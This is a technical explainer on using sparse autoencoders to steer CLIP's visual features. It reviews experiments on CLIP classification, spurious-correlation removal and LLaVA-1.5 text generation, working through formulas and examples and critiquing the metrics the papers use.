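# Steering CLIP's visual features with sparse autoencoders, and the effect on what a multimodal language model writes

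## How an image reaches the language model, and how a sparse autoencoder can edit it

A multimodal language model takes an image and a question and answers in text. Many open models of this kind join two networks that were developed separately. A vision encoder turns the image into a list of vectors, and a language model receives those vectors along with the user's words. The vision encoder is often CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. Researchers who study what happens between the two networks often use LLaVA, an open model from 2023 that connects CLIP to a language model called Vicuna.

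A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small additional network with thousands of units, each with a learned direction. It rewrites each of the encoder's vectors as a sum of a few of these directions. A unit and its direction are together called a feature. Many features each respond to one visible thing, such as pencils or knives. Researchers can therefore turn up the pencil feature inside the encoder, leave the rest of the model unchanged, and see whether the output changes as if there were a pencil in the picture. They call this steering. It came to vision from work on text-only language models, and its users want both to understand what a network computes and to gain some control over it. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach et al., 2025) describes both aims as crucial to AI safety.

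Steering also tests whether a feature affects the model in the way its name suggests. Researchers usually name a feature by looking at the images that activate it most, which is evidence only of a correlation. If turning the feature up makes CLIP classify an image of a beach as a pencil, or makes LLaVA write about pencils, then later parts of the network respond to the feature's direction roughly as they would to a pencil. CLIP's classification and LLaVA's text depend on different vectors inside the same encoder, so a change in the classification does not guarantee a change in the text.

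### CLIP and its vision transformer

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder that OpenAI trained together. The paper that introduced it, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), describes a training set of 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. Both encoders end in a vector of the same length. Training adjusts them so that an image and its own text get similar vectors, while an image and some other image's text get dissimilar ones (hence "contrastive" in CLIP's full name, Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training). Similarity here means the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

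sim(image, text) = (image vector · text vector) / (‖image vector‖ ‖text vector‖)

The formula divides by the lengths, so only the directions count.

After this training, CLIP can classify images into categories it was not trained to recognize. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. The experimenter puts the name of each candidate class into a sentence such as "A photo of a tabby cat", runs the sentences through the text encoder, and picks the class whose text vector is most similar to the image vector. The experimenter can use any list of classes, but in a steering experiment the same edit may look precise against a list of ten words and diffuse against a list of five thousand.

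The versions of CLIP discussed here use a vision transformer as their image encoder. It cuts the image into non-overlapping squares and turns each one into a vector called a patch token. It also adds a CLS (short for "class") token, a vector that corresponds to no part of the image. All the tokens then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, in which every token takes in information from the others, and a small feed-forward network that works on each token separately. Each step computes an update and adds it to the token's running vector, which is called the residual stream. The SAEs in the CLIP steering experiments mostly work on this vector between two layers. An edit there carries forward because later layers add to the vector rather than replacing it.

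After the last layer, CLIP multiplies only the CLS token by a matrix and uses the result as the image vector. The patch tokens can therefore affect a classification only through information that attention has already moved into the CLS token.

LLaVA's encoder, ViT-L/14, is a large vision transformer with patches 14 pixels wide. Joseph and colleagues use ViT-B-32, a smaller one with patches 32 pixels wide, so their features come from a different encoder than LLaVA's.

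### From CLIP to LLaVA-1.5

The LLaVA version most relevant to the experiments is LLaVA-1.5, which Liu, Li and colleagues introduced in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023). It combines CLIP's ViT-L/14 at a resolution of 336 by 336 pixels, a projector and Vicuna v1.5. The encoder divides the image into a 24 × 24 grid of patches, each 14 pixels wide, which gives 576 patch tokens of 1,024 numbers each. The projector, a two-layer network, maps these tokens to vectors of the size that Vicuna uses for words. (The original LLaVA used a single linear layer instead.) *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes the language model's input as the 576 projected vectors followed by the vectors of the text prompt. Vicuna then generates the answer piece by piece. Its 7-billion-parameter version has 32 layers and the encoder has 24,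 according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026), which tests additional connections between the two. Standard LLaVA-1.5 has no such connections, so Vicuna receives information about the image only through the 576 vectors.

An SAE that fits the public version of CLIP should also fit the CLIP inside LLaVA, because LLaVA's original training recipe keeps the vision encoder's weights frozen. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes two stages. The first trains only the projector, on 595,000 images with captions, and the second trains the projector and the language model together on examples of questions and answers. LLaVA-1.5 kept the recipe's settings with few changes. Pach and colleagues rely on this match between the two CLIPs when they insert an SAE for a fixed, pretrained CLIP into LLaVA. The match may not hold for every later version. A configuration file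 for LLaVA 1.6 on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, includes a learning rate for the vision encoder, which suggests that training altered the encoder in that version.

After every layer, CLIP has a vector for its CLS token and for each patch token, but LLaVA uses only some of these. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu and colleagues compared the patch tokens from before and after CLIP's last layer. On ScienceQA, a benchmark of multiple-choice science questions, LLaVA answered 90.92% correctly with the tokens from before the last layer and 89.96% with those from after it, a difference of about 40 questions out of 4,241. To explain the gap, they hypothesize that the last layer focuses more on global and abstract properties of the image, and the layer before it more on local detail.

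*GalLoP* (2024), a paper on adapting CLIP to new classification tasks, gives a more mechanical reason. CLIP's training objective depends only on the CLS token, so nothing in training pushes the patch tokens from the last layer to be useful, and *GalLoP* describes them as low in quality. The patch tokens one layer earlier do affect the objective, because the CLS token draws on them in the final attention step. The two explanations are compatible, and both favour the penultimate layer.

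LLaVA-1.5 takes its image features from CLIP's second-to-last layer and leaves out the CLS token. The evidence for this is consistent, though some of it comes from neighbouring versions. Hugging Face's *LLaVa* page, part of the documentation for its Transformers software library, lists default values that it describes as similar to those of the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. The feature layer is −2, meaning the second from the end, and the number of image tokens is 576, which would be 577 with the CLS token. The same library's documentation for a later LLaVA model says that the "default" selection strategy, which the LLaVA-1.5 settings also use, removes the CLS token. In the code of vLLM, a program for running language models, the same setting subtracts one from the encoder's token count. The configuration file for LLaVA 1.6 also specifies "patch" features from layer −2.

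An edit can therefore change CLIP's classification without changing LLaVA's text, provided it does not affect the features LLaVA takes from CLIP. Whether it affects them depends on the depth of the edit as well as the kind of token. If an experimenter edits the CLS token in the middle of the encoder, the patch tokens can pick up the change through attention in later layers, and some of it may reach Vicuna. An edit to the CLS token after the penultimate layer cannot reach Vicuna this way.

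| Where the edit sits | CLIP's classification | LLaVA-1.5's text |
|---|---|---|
| Patch tokens, up to and including the output of the penultimate layer | Can change, through later attention by the CLS token | Can change |
| CLS token, before the penultimate layer | Can change | Can change, but only through the patch tokens |
| CLS token, at the output of the penultimate layer | Can change | Cannot change |
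| CLS token, at the output of the last layer | Can change | Cannot change |
| Patch tokens, at the output of the last layer | Cannot change | Cannot change |

The table is based only on how the components are connected, so "can change" doesn't mean that a given edit will have a visible effect. For their steering experiments, Pach and colleagues train the SAE on token vectors from after layer 22. If they count layers from zero, as they seem to, this is the 23rd of 24 layers, which is exactly where LLaVA takes its patch tokens.

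### What a sparse autoencoder computes

A neuron, meaning one of the 1,024 coordinates in CLIP's running vector, is usually hard to interpret. In an example from Pach and colleagues, the same neuron may respond to both cellphones and rulers. A common explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which is that the network represents concepts as combinations of neurons, so several concepts share the same coordinates. If so, the natural units to interpret are directions in the vector space, and the SAE is a method for finding them without labels.

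It has two halves. The encoder (the SAE's own, distinct from the vision encoder) takes a vector v and computes a list of activations a, one number for each feature. The decoder turns this list back into an approximation of v:

a = σ(W_enc(v − b))

v̂ = W_dec a + b

W_enc and W_dec are learned matrices, b is a learned offset, and σ is a function that sets most of the activations to zero. Each feature's direction is one column of W_dec. The reconstruction v̂ is therefore the offset plus the sum of these directions, each weighted by its feature's activation.

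The list a is normally longer than v. Pach and colleagues try SAEs with between 1 and 64 times as many features as CLIP's vector has coordinates, and 64 × 1,024 comes to 65,536. With so many directions available, perfect reconstruction would be easy and uninformative if the SAE could use all of them at once. Training therefore minimises a loss with two terms:

loss = ‖v − v̂‖² + λ Σ|a_j|

The term on the left penalises reconstruction error, the sum on the right (the L1 penalty) penalises activation, and the constant λ sets their relative weight. To lower the total, the SAE must learn directions that recur across many images, so that it can reconstruct any one vector from only a few of them.

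The plain version combines the L1 penalty with the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The penalty also shrinks activations that should be large. TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the K largest activations for each vector. BatchTopK instead keeps an average of K activations per vector across a batch, so a crowded patch can use more features than an empty one. Matryoshka SAEs change the reconstruction term. They arrange the features in nested groups and require each group to reconstruct the vector without the features outside it, which pushes broad concepts into the small inner groups and leaves detail to the outer ones. They can use either ReLU or BatchTopK.

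None of these losses uses labels for concepts such as pencils, so researchers have to check afterwards whether a feature stands for one concept. They can do this by eye or with a metric such as the monosemanticity score of Pach and colleagues, which measures how similar the images that activate a feature are to one another.

### Clamping, scaling and adding

Suppose that the vector for one patch has three coordinates instead of 1,024, that v = (3, 1, 0.5), and that the offset b is zero. The SAE finds two active features. Call them "pencil", with direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and activation 2, and "table", with direction (1, 0, 0) and activation 1.5. Both directions have length 1. The reconstruction is

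2 · (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 1.5 · (1, 0, 0) = (2.7, 1.6, 0).

Clamping sets a feature's activation to a chosen value, whatever it was before. With the pencil feature at 10 instead of 2, the decoder returns

10 · (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 1.5 · (1, 0, 0) = (7.5, 8, 0).

Pach and colleagues clamp a feature this way on every token that goes to LLaVA's projector, and Joseph and colleagues clamp across all patches in CLIP. Every patch, including those that show sky or tabletop, ends up with the same value for the pencil feature.

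Scaling multiplies the activation by a factor. On this patch, a factor of 5 gives the same result as the clamp, since 5 × 2 = 10. On a patch where the pencil feature's activation is zero, scaling leaves it at zero, while the clamp still sets it to 10. Scaling can therefore strengthen or weaken a concept the SAE has detected, but it cannot add a new one.

The remaining edit adds a fixed multiple of the feature's decoder direction directly to v, without running the SAE on the image. Adding 8 times the pencil direction to (3, 1, 0.5) gives (7.8, 7.4, 0.5). Every patch moves by the same step, so a patch that already had a strong pencil activation still ends up with a stronger one than the others, whereas a clamp would set them all to the same value.

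### The reconstruction error and the fair baseline

The SAE did not rebuild v exactly. The part it missed, v − v̂ = (0.3, −0.6, 0.5), is the reconstruction error. Its length is about 0.84, roughly a quarter of the length of v. The error includes all of v's third coordinate because neither feature has a component there.

An experimenter who clamps a feature has to decide what to do with this remainder. One option is to replace the original vector with the edited reconstruction, as Pach and colleagues do in LLaVA. The vector is then (7.5, 8, 0), and the error is lost. The other option is to add the error back after the edit, which gives (7.8, 7.4, 0.5), the same vector that came from adding 8 times the pencil direction to v. The two match because, when the error is kept, clamping a feature from activation a to a new value c always adds (c − a) times its direction to the original vector and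 changes nothing else. The size of this step depends on the patch, since a varies between patches.

| Edit to the pencil feature | Edited reconstruction only | Error added back |
|---|---|---|
| None | (2.7, 1.6, 0) | (3, 1, 0.5) |
| Clamp to 10 | (7.5, 8, 0) | (7.8, 7.4, 0.5) |
| Clamp to 0 | (1.5, 0, 0) | (1.8, −0.6, 0.5) |

If the experimenter passes on reconstructions, the vector changes even when no feature is edited. In the row without an edit, it goes from (3, 1, 0.5) to (2.7, 1.6, 0). In LLaVA this happens to all 576 patch tokens, each with its own error. Comparing the original model with the steered one therefore measures the combined effect of the edit and the reconstruction error. To isolate the effect of the edit, the experimenter has to run the model on the unedited reconstruction and compare the steered output with that. The vectors in the two runs then differ only by a multiple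 of the pencil direction.

When a feature is suppressed, reconstruction damage can be mistaken for the effect of the edit. Suppose the pencil in the picture is small, the third coordinate carries the fine detail needed to recognise it, and LLaVA stops mentioning the pencil after the feature is clamped to zero. The cause may be the missing feature or the missing third coordinate. If it is the coordinate, LLaVA would also have left out the pencil when given the unedited reconstruction. Insertion is less prone to this error, since reconstruction damage is unlikely to make a model write about one particular object that is not there. But the damage can still make descriptions vaguer or less accurate, and a study that reports how much steering reduces a model's general quality will then wrongly attribute that harm to the feature.

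Adding the error back solves this problem, because an unedited run is then identical to the original model. But it can also make suppression incomplete. If the SAE captures only part of the concept, the rest stays in the error, and the language model may still use it.

### How far a strong clamp moves the vector

The original vector v has a length of √10.25, or about 3.2. Clamping the pencil feature from 2 to 10 moves the vector by 8 units, two and a half times that length, and with the error kept the result is about 10.8 long. The edit also weakens the relative effect of the coordinates it didn't change. Transformer layers rescale each vector to a standard size before they process it, so a coordinate's effect depends largely on its share of the vector's length. The third coordinate is still 0.5, but its share has fallen from about 16% to about 5%.

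Features also overlap. The pencil direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the table direction (1, 0, 0) are not at right angles, so a step of 8 along the pencil direction also moves the vector 4.8 units along the table direction. A later layer that is sensitive to tables may respond to an edit meant for pencils.

The SAE was trained on vectors that real images produce, and so were the layers of CLIP and LLaVA that process the edited vector. Their training included no case where the pencil activation was several times higher than any photograph causes, and equally high in all 576 patches. Joseph and colleagues mention this as one possible reason why some features in their experiments have scattered effects or none. A useful reference point for any steering strength is therefore the highest activation that the same feature reaches on ordinary images. An effect that appears below that level is some evidence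 of how the model responds to real pencils, while one that appears only far above it may just be a reaction to a vector unlike any that an image would produce.

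## Steering CLIP and measuring CLIP's own classifications

People steered CLIP's features before anyone measured the effect on a large scale. Joseph and colleagues name Hugo Fry and Gytis Daujotas among their predecessors. In 2024 Fry trained an SAE on the CLS token of a large CLIP vision transformer and found features for things like tennis, rain and taxidermy. Daujotas later edited such features, using an SAE trained on 1.4 million image embeddings, the summary vectors at CLIP's output. It had about 163,000 features, of which 35% were alive, meaning they activated for at least one image. To see what a feature did, Daujotas turned it up in an embedding, added the reconstruction error back, and passed the result to an image generator that takes CLIP embeddings as input. The generator drew a robin when the feature for the American robin was turned up. A human rater judged that 88% of 200 randomly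 chosen features clearly produced the expected change, though the edits used 7.5 times the highest activation in the data.

Someone has to look at each generated picture, which limits how many features a researcher can test this way. Joseph and colleagues used CLIP's own classifications instead, because a program can score those for thousands of features. They trained SAEs on the residual stream at each of the 12 layers of ViT-B/32, mostly with photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. Training did not use the labels. The residual stream has 768 coordinates, and each SAE has 64 times as many features, or 49,152.

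### How many features are active at once

A typical patch token activates 300 to 700 of these features. By comparison, Joseph and colleagues found an average of 20 to 50 active features per token in SAEs that other researchers had trained on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. At every layer, patches near the centre of the image activate more features than those at the edge. The CLS token activates few features in the early layers and many more around layers 6 and 7, when it presumably starts to collect information about the image.

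The gap between CLIP and GPT-2 depends partly on the SAE's sparsity penalty. Joseph and colleagues also trained SAEs on the outputs of CLIP's feed-forward networks. In layer 3, reducing the penalty to a tenth raised the average number of active features per token from 417 to 1,978, and the share of variance reconstructed from 78% to 98%. Their Top-K SAEs, with 64 active features per token, reconstruct between 68% and 83% of the variance, depending on the layer. So an SAE can describe CLIP's patches about as sparsely as GPT-2's words, but it loses a good deal of information.

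Several hundred features together describe each image patch. If some of them overlap in meaning, suppressing one to steer CLIP may leave most of the concept in place.

### From a clamped feature to a steerability score

Joseph and colleagues measure a feature's effect with a vocabulary of about 5,000 words in place of the usual class names. They compute how well an image matches each word and convert the matches into probabilities that add up to 1. Then they clamp the feature across all patches, run the image again and compare the two sets of probabilities. The feature's steerability is

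S = (1/N) Σ_images Σ_words (P_after − P_before)²

where N is the number of images. The formula as printed in their paper has only the sum over images, which would give 5,000 separate values, one per word. The sum over words is implicit, and Joseph and colleagues use it when they work out what the score means.

Suppose no word had much probability before the edit and n words share all of it equally afterwards. Each contributes (1/n)², so the score is n × (1/n)² = 1/n. A feature that moves all the probability to one word scores 1, while one that spreads it over ten words scores 0.1. Without the squares, the total change would be about the same in both cases. Joseph and colleagues call a feature steerable if it scores above 0.10, which under these assumptions means it concentrates the probability on fewer than ten words.

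The assumptions fail if CLIP gave one concept a high probability before the edit. For example, if CLIP gives "beach" a probability of 40% for an image and the rest is spread thinly, an edit that spreads all the probability evenly over the vocabulary scores about 0.4² = 0.16. That is above the threshold, even though the edit erased a concept without promoting another.

The score also ignores whether the promoted words are related. A feature that splits the probability between "carrot" and "organization" (their example) gets 0.5, the same as one that splits it between two words for trees. Joseph and colleagues acknowledge this and propose a supplementary measure, the average distance of the promoted words from the centre of the vocabulary:

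D = Σ_words P(word) × ‖word vector − mean word vector‖

They report that D correlates with their own impression of which features have a single meaning. They justify it for the case where the word vectors are spread evenly over a sphere, so that their mean is close to zero. But in that case every word is at distance 1 from the mean, so D is 1 for every feature, whatever words it promotes. A better measure would be the length of the probability-weighted average of the word vectors, which is large only when the promoted words point in similar directions.

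### What the steerable features do

For the main results, Joseph and colleagues clamp features at a strength of 150, because higher values made no further difference. Clamping a "dragon" feature puts nearly all the probability on the word "dragon". A "tree" feature promotes words for trees, and an "apache" feature spreads its effect across words related to helicopters, such as "aircraft", "aviation" and "rescue". Many features have almost no effect or promote hundreds of words at once.

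Some of these diffuse features may have a clear meaning that the vocabulary has no word for. One feature promotes "sand", "desert", "beach", "ground" and "floor", along with "rings", "mouse" and "shell", without ever favoring one of them. Joseph and colleagues think its true concept is missing from the vocabulary. That is plausible for the first five words, but a feature that covers several concepts would produce the same pattern.

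Of 12,000 features tested at layer 11, 1,322 (11%) scored above 0.10. About 100 were "perfectly" steerable, meaning that a single word ends up with all the probability. In the deeper layers, typically 10 to 15% of features are steerable.

Layer 11 is the last of the encoder's 12 layers, counting from zero. The paper's tables place the Top-K SAEs after each layer. If the SAE in this test is also placed there, the whole effect must come from the CLS token, which the SAE also covers. Once steering is so strong that further increases change nothing, the feature's direction outweighs everything else in that token, and CLIP produces nearly the same image vector for every picture. The score at layer 11 would then mostly depend on which text vectors lie near the feature's direction after CLIP has normalised and projected it. This helps to name a feature, but it's weaker evidence about how the feature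 affects CLIP's processing of an image, because hardly any processing remains after layer 11.

### More units rather than better ones

The same test can be run on neurons, and the comparison shows the SAE's clearest advantage. Joseph and colleagues steered a quarter of the features and a quarter of the neurons at layer 11 and counted the words each set could strongly promote, a measure they call concept coverage. The features covered about 11% of the vocabulary (some 550 words) and the neurons about 1% (some 50 words).

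Individual features are about as likely to be steerable as individual neurons, though, and some neurons match the strongest features. The SAE reaches more words because it has more units. It has 64 features for every neuron but reaches only about 11 times as many words, so the average feature adds less to the coverage than the average neuron does.

The SAE can still be useful because it provides 49,152 directions to test, while CLIP has only 768 neurons per layer. But an experimenter could also get 49,152 directions by drawing them at random, or by taking the differences between the vectors of pairs of images. Running the same test on such a set would show how much of the coverage depends on what the SAE learned, and how much would come from any large collection of directions.

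### Removing blond hair and backgrounds

In a second group of experiments, Joseph and colleagues suppress features to correct known errors. A classifier often relies on something that merely tends to accompany the right answer. CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities, has labels for gender and for hair colour, and the task is to classify gender without being misled by blond hair. Waterbirds consists of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. The task is to tell water birds from land birds whatever the background. In both cases the important number is the accuracy for the worst group, such as water birds on land, since a good average can hide it. (A third task, which concerns written words in images, raises separate questions.)

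They find the features for blond hair by splitting the training images into blond and not blond and comparing each feature's average activation in the two sets. They then clamp to zero every feature whose average is higher for blond people by at least a threshold τ. They try many values of τ on a validation set and test the chosen one on new images. Under a strict rule, τ must give the best accuracy both overall and for the worst group. Under a relaxed rule, they prioritize the worst group and accept a loss of up to 4% in the others. As controls, they remove random features and apply the whole procedure to neurons.

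| Worst-group accuracy | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited CLIP | 77.78% | 22.43% |
| Random features, best result under the relaxed rule | 78.89% | 22.59% |
| Selected neurons, best result under the relaxed rule | 80.56% | 22.43% |
| Selected features, strict rule | 81.11% (layers 7 and 8) | 24.61% (layer 2) |
| Selected features, relaxed rule | 86.67% (layer 9) | 36.60% (layer 5) |

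Overall accuracy rose in the best relaxed runs, from 92.78% to 94.72% on CelebA and from 68.81% to 70.07% on Waterbirds.

The gains under the strict rule are small. The CelebA percentages all fit a worst group of 180 images. If that is its size, the improvement from 77.78% to 81.11% is six more correct answers. It is also the best result from 58 combinations of layer and SAE. However, the best SAE at each of the 12 layers improved the worst group by at least one percentage point, which is evidence of a real effect. The relaxed rule's result is more convincing, with 16 more correct answers out of 180. On Waterbirds, the percentages fit a group of 642, and the relaxed rule adds about 91 correct answers. CLIP still gets almost two thirds of that group wrong, which is worse than guessing.

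Both controls are weaker than they look, because only a few hundred of the 49,152 features are active, so a randomly chosen feature is already at zero on most patches and removing it usually changes nothing. A harder test would remove random features that are as active as the selected ones. The control still rules out reconstruction error as the explanation for the gains, since removing random features involves the same pass through the SAE and accuracy stayed at the level of the unedited model.

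Setting values to zero puts neurons at a disadvantage. Features are normally zero but neurons rarely are, so the edit may push a neuron to a value it seldom takes. Replacing each neuron's value with its average would be fairer. On Waterbirds, the neuron results are identical to unedited CLIP's at all 12 layers under both rules. This suggests that the search for τ ended with a setting that removed nothing important, and that the experiment didn't really test what a well-chosen set of neurons could do.

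Joseph and colleagues suggest that properties that spread across an image, such as backgrounds, are easier to separate in early layers, before they mix with other information, and that local properties, such as hair colour, are easier to separate in later layers. The order of the best layers agrees with this under both rules. But with only two datasets, some other difference between faces and birds could also explain the order.

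### Amplifying what an image already contains

Each edit so far has targeted a chosen concept. In *Visual Sparse Steering*, Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025) try to make CLIP's classifications more accurate without choosing a concept. Their method, VS2, strengthens all the features that the SAE finds in an image. It needs no labels, but in the main experiments it requires an SAE trained on unlabelled images from the same dataset.

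The SAE works on the CLS token after the last layer. For ViT-B/32 it has 3,072 features and keeps the 64 most active ones. VS2 then takes these steps:

1. Encode the CLS vector x to get its list of active features, a.
2. Decode a as it is, and decode it again with every activation multiplied by a factor γ, such as 1.5.
3. Subtract the first result from the second to get a steering vector v.
4. Add λv to the original x, where λ sets the strength, and rescale the sum to the length of x.

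Because VS2 adds v to the original vector, it does not pass on the reconstruction in place of x. The baselines show why that matters. Here are the results for ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-100 (tiny pictures in 100 classes), CUB-200 (200 species of birds) and Tiny-ImageNet (a reduced ImageNet), with changes in percentage points:

| CLS vector | CIFAR-100 | CUB-200 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.96% | 55.06% | 61.08% |
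| Replaced with its reconstruction | −0.54 | −3.63 | −6.24 |
| Replaced with an amplified reconstruction | +2.85 | −1.78 | −2.27 |
| VS2 | +4.12 | +1.08 | +1.84 |

With the smaller ViT-B/32, reconstruction alone lowers the Tiny-ImageNet score by 20.31 points. *Sparse CLIP*, which proposes building sparsity into CLIP's training, also describes worse performance on downstream tasks as a frequent problem with SAEs added after training.

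VS2 improves accuracy on all nine datasets that Chatzoudis and colleagues tried when the SAE was trained on the same dataset. The largest gain is 4.12 points, on CIFAR-100. Besides the three main datasets, there are six that cover aircraft, food, flowers, everyday objects, scenes and satellite images, where VS2 adds 0.48 to 3.04 points with ViT-B/32. With the larger ViT-L/14, it adds 0.94 to 1.76 points on the three main datasets.

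### Why amplifying every feature helps

The formula for the SAE gives a simpler description of what VS2 does. The decoder's offset b cancels in the subtraction, which leaves v = (γ − 1)(x̂ − b), where x̂ is the reconstruction. Write e for the reconstruction error x − x̂, and α for λ(γ − 1). Before rescaling, the steered vector is

x + α(x − b) − αe.

If the offset b is close to the dataset's average CLS vector, VS2 pushes each image away from the average image, apart from the error term. Chatzoudis and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and call this centroid-deviation steering. Their best settings on CIFAR-100 with ViT-B/32 are λ = 2.1 and γ = 1.5, which gives α = 1.05, so the image's distance from b roughly doubles.

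The formula no longer contains the individual features. With a perfect SAE, e would be zero, and one could get the same result by subtracting b from x, without training an SAE. That subtraction would be an informative control, but the baselines in the paper's main table are the unedited model and versions of the reconstruction.

Pushing away from the average can help because CLIP may favour some classes for every image. Ignoring the final normalisation, the steered vector's score for a class is proportional to the original score minus α/(1 + α) times the average image's score for that class. For α = 1.05, that fraction is about one half. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a picture of a tractor scores 0.30 for "lawn mower" and 0.29 for "tractor", while the average image scores 0.24 and 0.20. Subtracting half of the average image's scores leaves 0.18 for "lawn mower" and 0.19 for "tractor",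 so CLIP picks "tractor".

On CIFAR-100, accuracy for tractors, which unedited CLIP had most often mistaken for lawn mowers, rose from 55% to 80%. Accuracy for forests, which it had confused with pine trees, rose from 35% to 58%. Chatzoudis and colleagues attribute these gains to amplifying details that set an image apart from similar classes. Correcting for classes that CLIP generally favours would produce a similar pattern, and the accuracy figures alone aren't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

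The error term explains when VS2 lowers accuracy. Chatzoudis and colleagues trained one SAE on the three main datasets together and applied it to all nine. Accuracy fell from 24.87% to 18.57% on aircraft and from 51.79% to 45.78% on scenes. It also fell by 2.95 points on CUB-200, even though the SAE had trained on that dataset. The SAE's squared reconstruction error on CUB-200's bird images was about 1.9 times the error from always predicting the average vector. On CIFAR-100, where the ratio was about 0.2, VS2 still raised accuracy by 3.56 points.

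They therefore add a safeguard that skips steering for any image with a high reconstruction error. It works on aircraft and scenes, where VS2 then steers few images or none, so accuracy returns to about the level of unedited CLIP. But it fails on satellite images, 54% of which VS2 still steered with the most cautious threshold. Accuracy on them was 30.39%, below both unedited CLIP (31.61%) and steering without the safeguard (30.76%).

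### Reconstruction and the task

An SAE learns to rebuild vectors, so its most active features may describe a background or pose that is irrelevant to the class. VS2 strengthens these along with the useful ones. To estimate how much choosing features better could help, Chatzoudis and colleagues built a variant called VS2++. For each test image, it uses DINOv2, a vision model from Meta, to retrieve the 50 most similar training images. It splits them into those with the most common label and the rest, then steers along the difference between the two groups' average feature activations.

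When VS2++ uses the true labels of the retrieved images, accuracy rises by up to 21.44 points on CIFAR-100, 20.47 on Tiny-ImageNet and 7.08 on CUB-200. Chatzoudis and colleagues present these gains as upper bounds, and conclude that useful features exist but are hard to pick out. They use the term "reconstruction-vs-task saliency gap" for the difference between what matters for reconstructing a vector and what matters for the task.

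Most of the 21 points probably don't come from the features. As a control, Chatzoudis and colleagues steered along the difference between the groups' average CLIP vectors, without an SAE. On Tiny-ImageNet with ViT-B/32 and true labels, the control gained 23.74 points and VS2++ gained 16.63. With labels that CLIP guessed, VS2++ did better in four of six comparisons. Two of those four margins were below 0.2 points. The other two were on CUB-200, where VS2++ gained 1.05 and 1.96 points while the control lost accuracy. DINOv2 also contributes information, since it is used to select the similar images. So the features seem to help distinguish bird species, and on the other datasets the retrieved images account for nearly all of the gain.

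A change to the SAE's training provides better evidence for the gap. Chatzoudis and colleagues added a loss term that pulls each image's feature activations towards the average for its class, which requires labels during training. With ViT-B/32 on CIFAR-100, steering with this SAE reached 70.64% accuracy, compared with 64.52% for VS2. In a separate test, as they raised the new term's weight from 0.1 to 2.0, the share of variance that the SAE failed to reconstruct grew from 34% to 57%, while accuracy rose from 68.80% to 70.76%. On the other two datasets, the new term changed accuracy by half a percentage point or less.

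### Whether LLaVA would read these edits

Neither Joseph and colleagues nor Chatzoudis and colleagues measure generated text. Many of their edits could not affect the text LLaVA-1.5 generates, because the model uses only the patch tokens from CLIP's penultimate layer. In Joseph and colleagues' 12-layer encoder, the equivalent is the output of layer 10.

| Experiment | Place of the edit | Could LLaVA read an edit in the equivalent place? |
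|---|---|---|
| Steerability scores at layer 11 | All tokens, last layer | No, if the SAE sits after the layer |
| Best results on CelebA and Waterbirds | Layers 2 to 9, with SAEs trained on all tokens | Yes |
| VS2 | CLS token, after the last layer | No |

The test of VS2 on ViT-L/14 is the closest to LLaVA's setup, because LLaVA-1.5 uses a higher-resolution version of that encoder. But here too, the edit comes too late in the encoder to affect LLaVA's input. Applying VS2 at earlier layers could change the patch tokens, but it also makes the classifications less accurate. On CIFAR-100 with ViT-B/16, Chatzoudis and colleagues got 68.08% accuracy when they steered only the last layer, 65.72% when they steered the last two, and 59.36%, below unedited CLIP's accuracy, when they steered the last three.

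The suppression experiments of Joseph and colleagues are the most relevant to LLaVA, because they edited features in the middle of the encoder and found specific effects. They showed that CLIP can classify a face by gender with less interference from hair colour. This does not establish that a language model receiving the edited patches would stop mentioning blond hair, because enough of the concept may survive in the other features or in the reconstruction error for the model to describe it.

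## Clamping single features in LLaVA's vision encoder

Pach and colleagues tested directly whether LLaVA's text changes when someone edits a feature in its vision encoder. They released a preprint in April 2025 and presented a revised version at NeurIPS later that year. The revision corrects a formula and several numbers and adds an experiment on longer answers, so the figures below come from it unless stated otherwise. Much of the paper is about a score for how interpretable a feature is, and they also recommend using this score to choose features to steer.

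### The monosemanticity score

A feature is monosemantic if it responds to a single concept. The score for a feature takes five steps:

1. Collect a large and varied set of images that the SAE was not trained on.
2. Run the images through a separate vision model, normally DINOv2, and compute the cosine similarity s of the resulting vectors for every pair of images.
3. Record the feature's activation on each image and rescale these values so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1.
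4. For every pair, multiply the two rescaled activations to get a weight w.
5. Take the weighted average of the similarities over all pairs of different images:

score = Σ w·s / Σ w

Suppose a feature has activations of 10 and 8 on two photographs of koalas and 0 on a photograph of a truck. The rescaled values are 1, 0.8 and 0. If the koalas have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.05 to the truck, only the koala pair has any weight, and the score is 0.9. Now suppose the truck's activation is 5 and the set also includes a photograph of a beach with an activation of 0. Pairs that include the beach have no weight, the other three have weights of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4, and the score falls to 0.45.

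The preprint's formula divides by the number of pairs instead of the sum of the weights. For the original three photographs, this gives a score of 0.24, even though the feature responds only to koalas. But both versions report the same scores, some as high as 1.00, and the preprint's formula could give 1.00 only if every image activated the feature fully. The mistake was therefore probably in the printed formula, not the calculations.

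To compare the score with human judgement, Pach and colleagues put 1,000 questions to 71 workers on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Each question showed two grids, each with the 16 images that most activate one feature or neuron, and asked which grid looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". Three people answered each question, and the majority answer agreed with the score in 82.8% of cases. Agreement was 56.6% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, and 100% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9. The preprint's main text gives 79.0% overall and 93.5% for the largest differences, but the table in its appendix averages about 82% and also reaches 100%.

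These overall figures give small and large differences equal weight. Two features picked at random usually have fairly similar scores, and for differences between 0.1 and 0.3, the agreement rates in the appendix table are 66% to 71%, where guessing would give 50%. The score is good at telling a very uniform set of images from a mixed one but much less reliable for ranking ordinary features.

### Features against neurons

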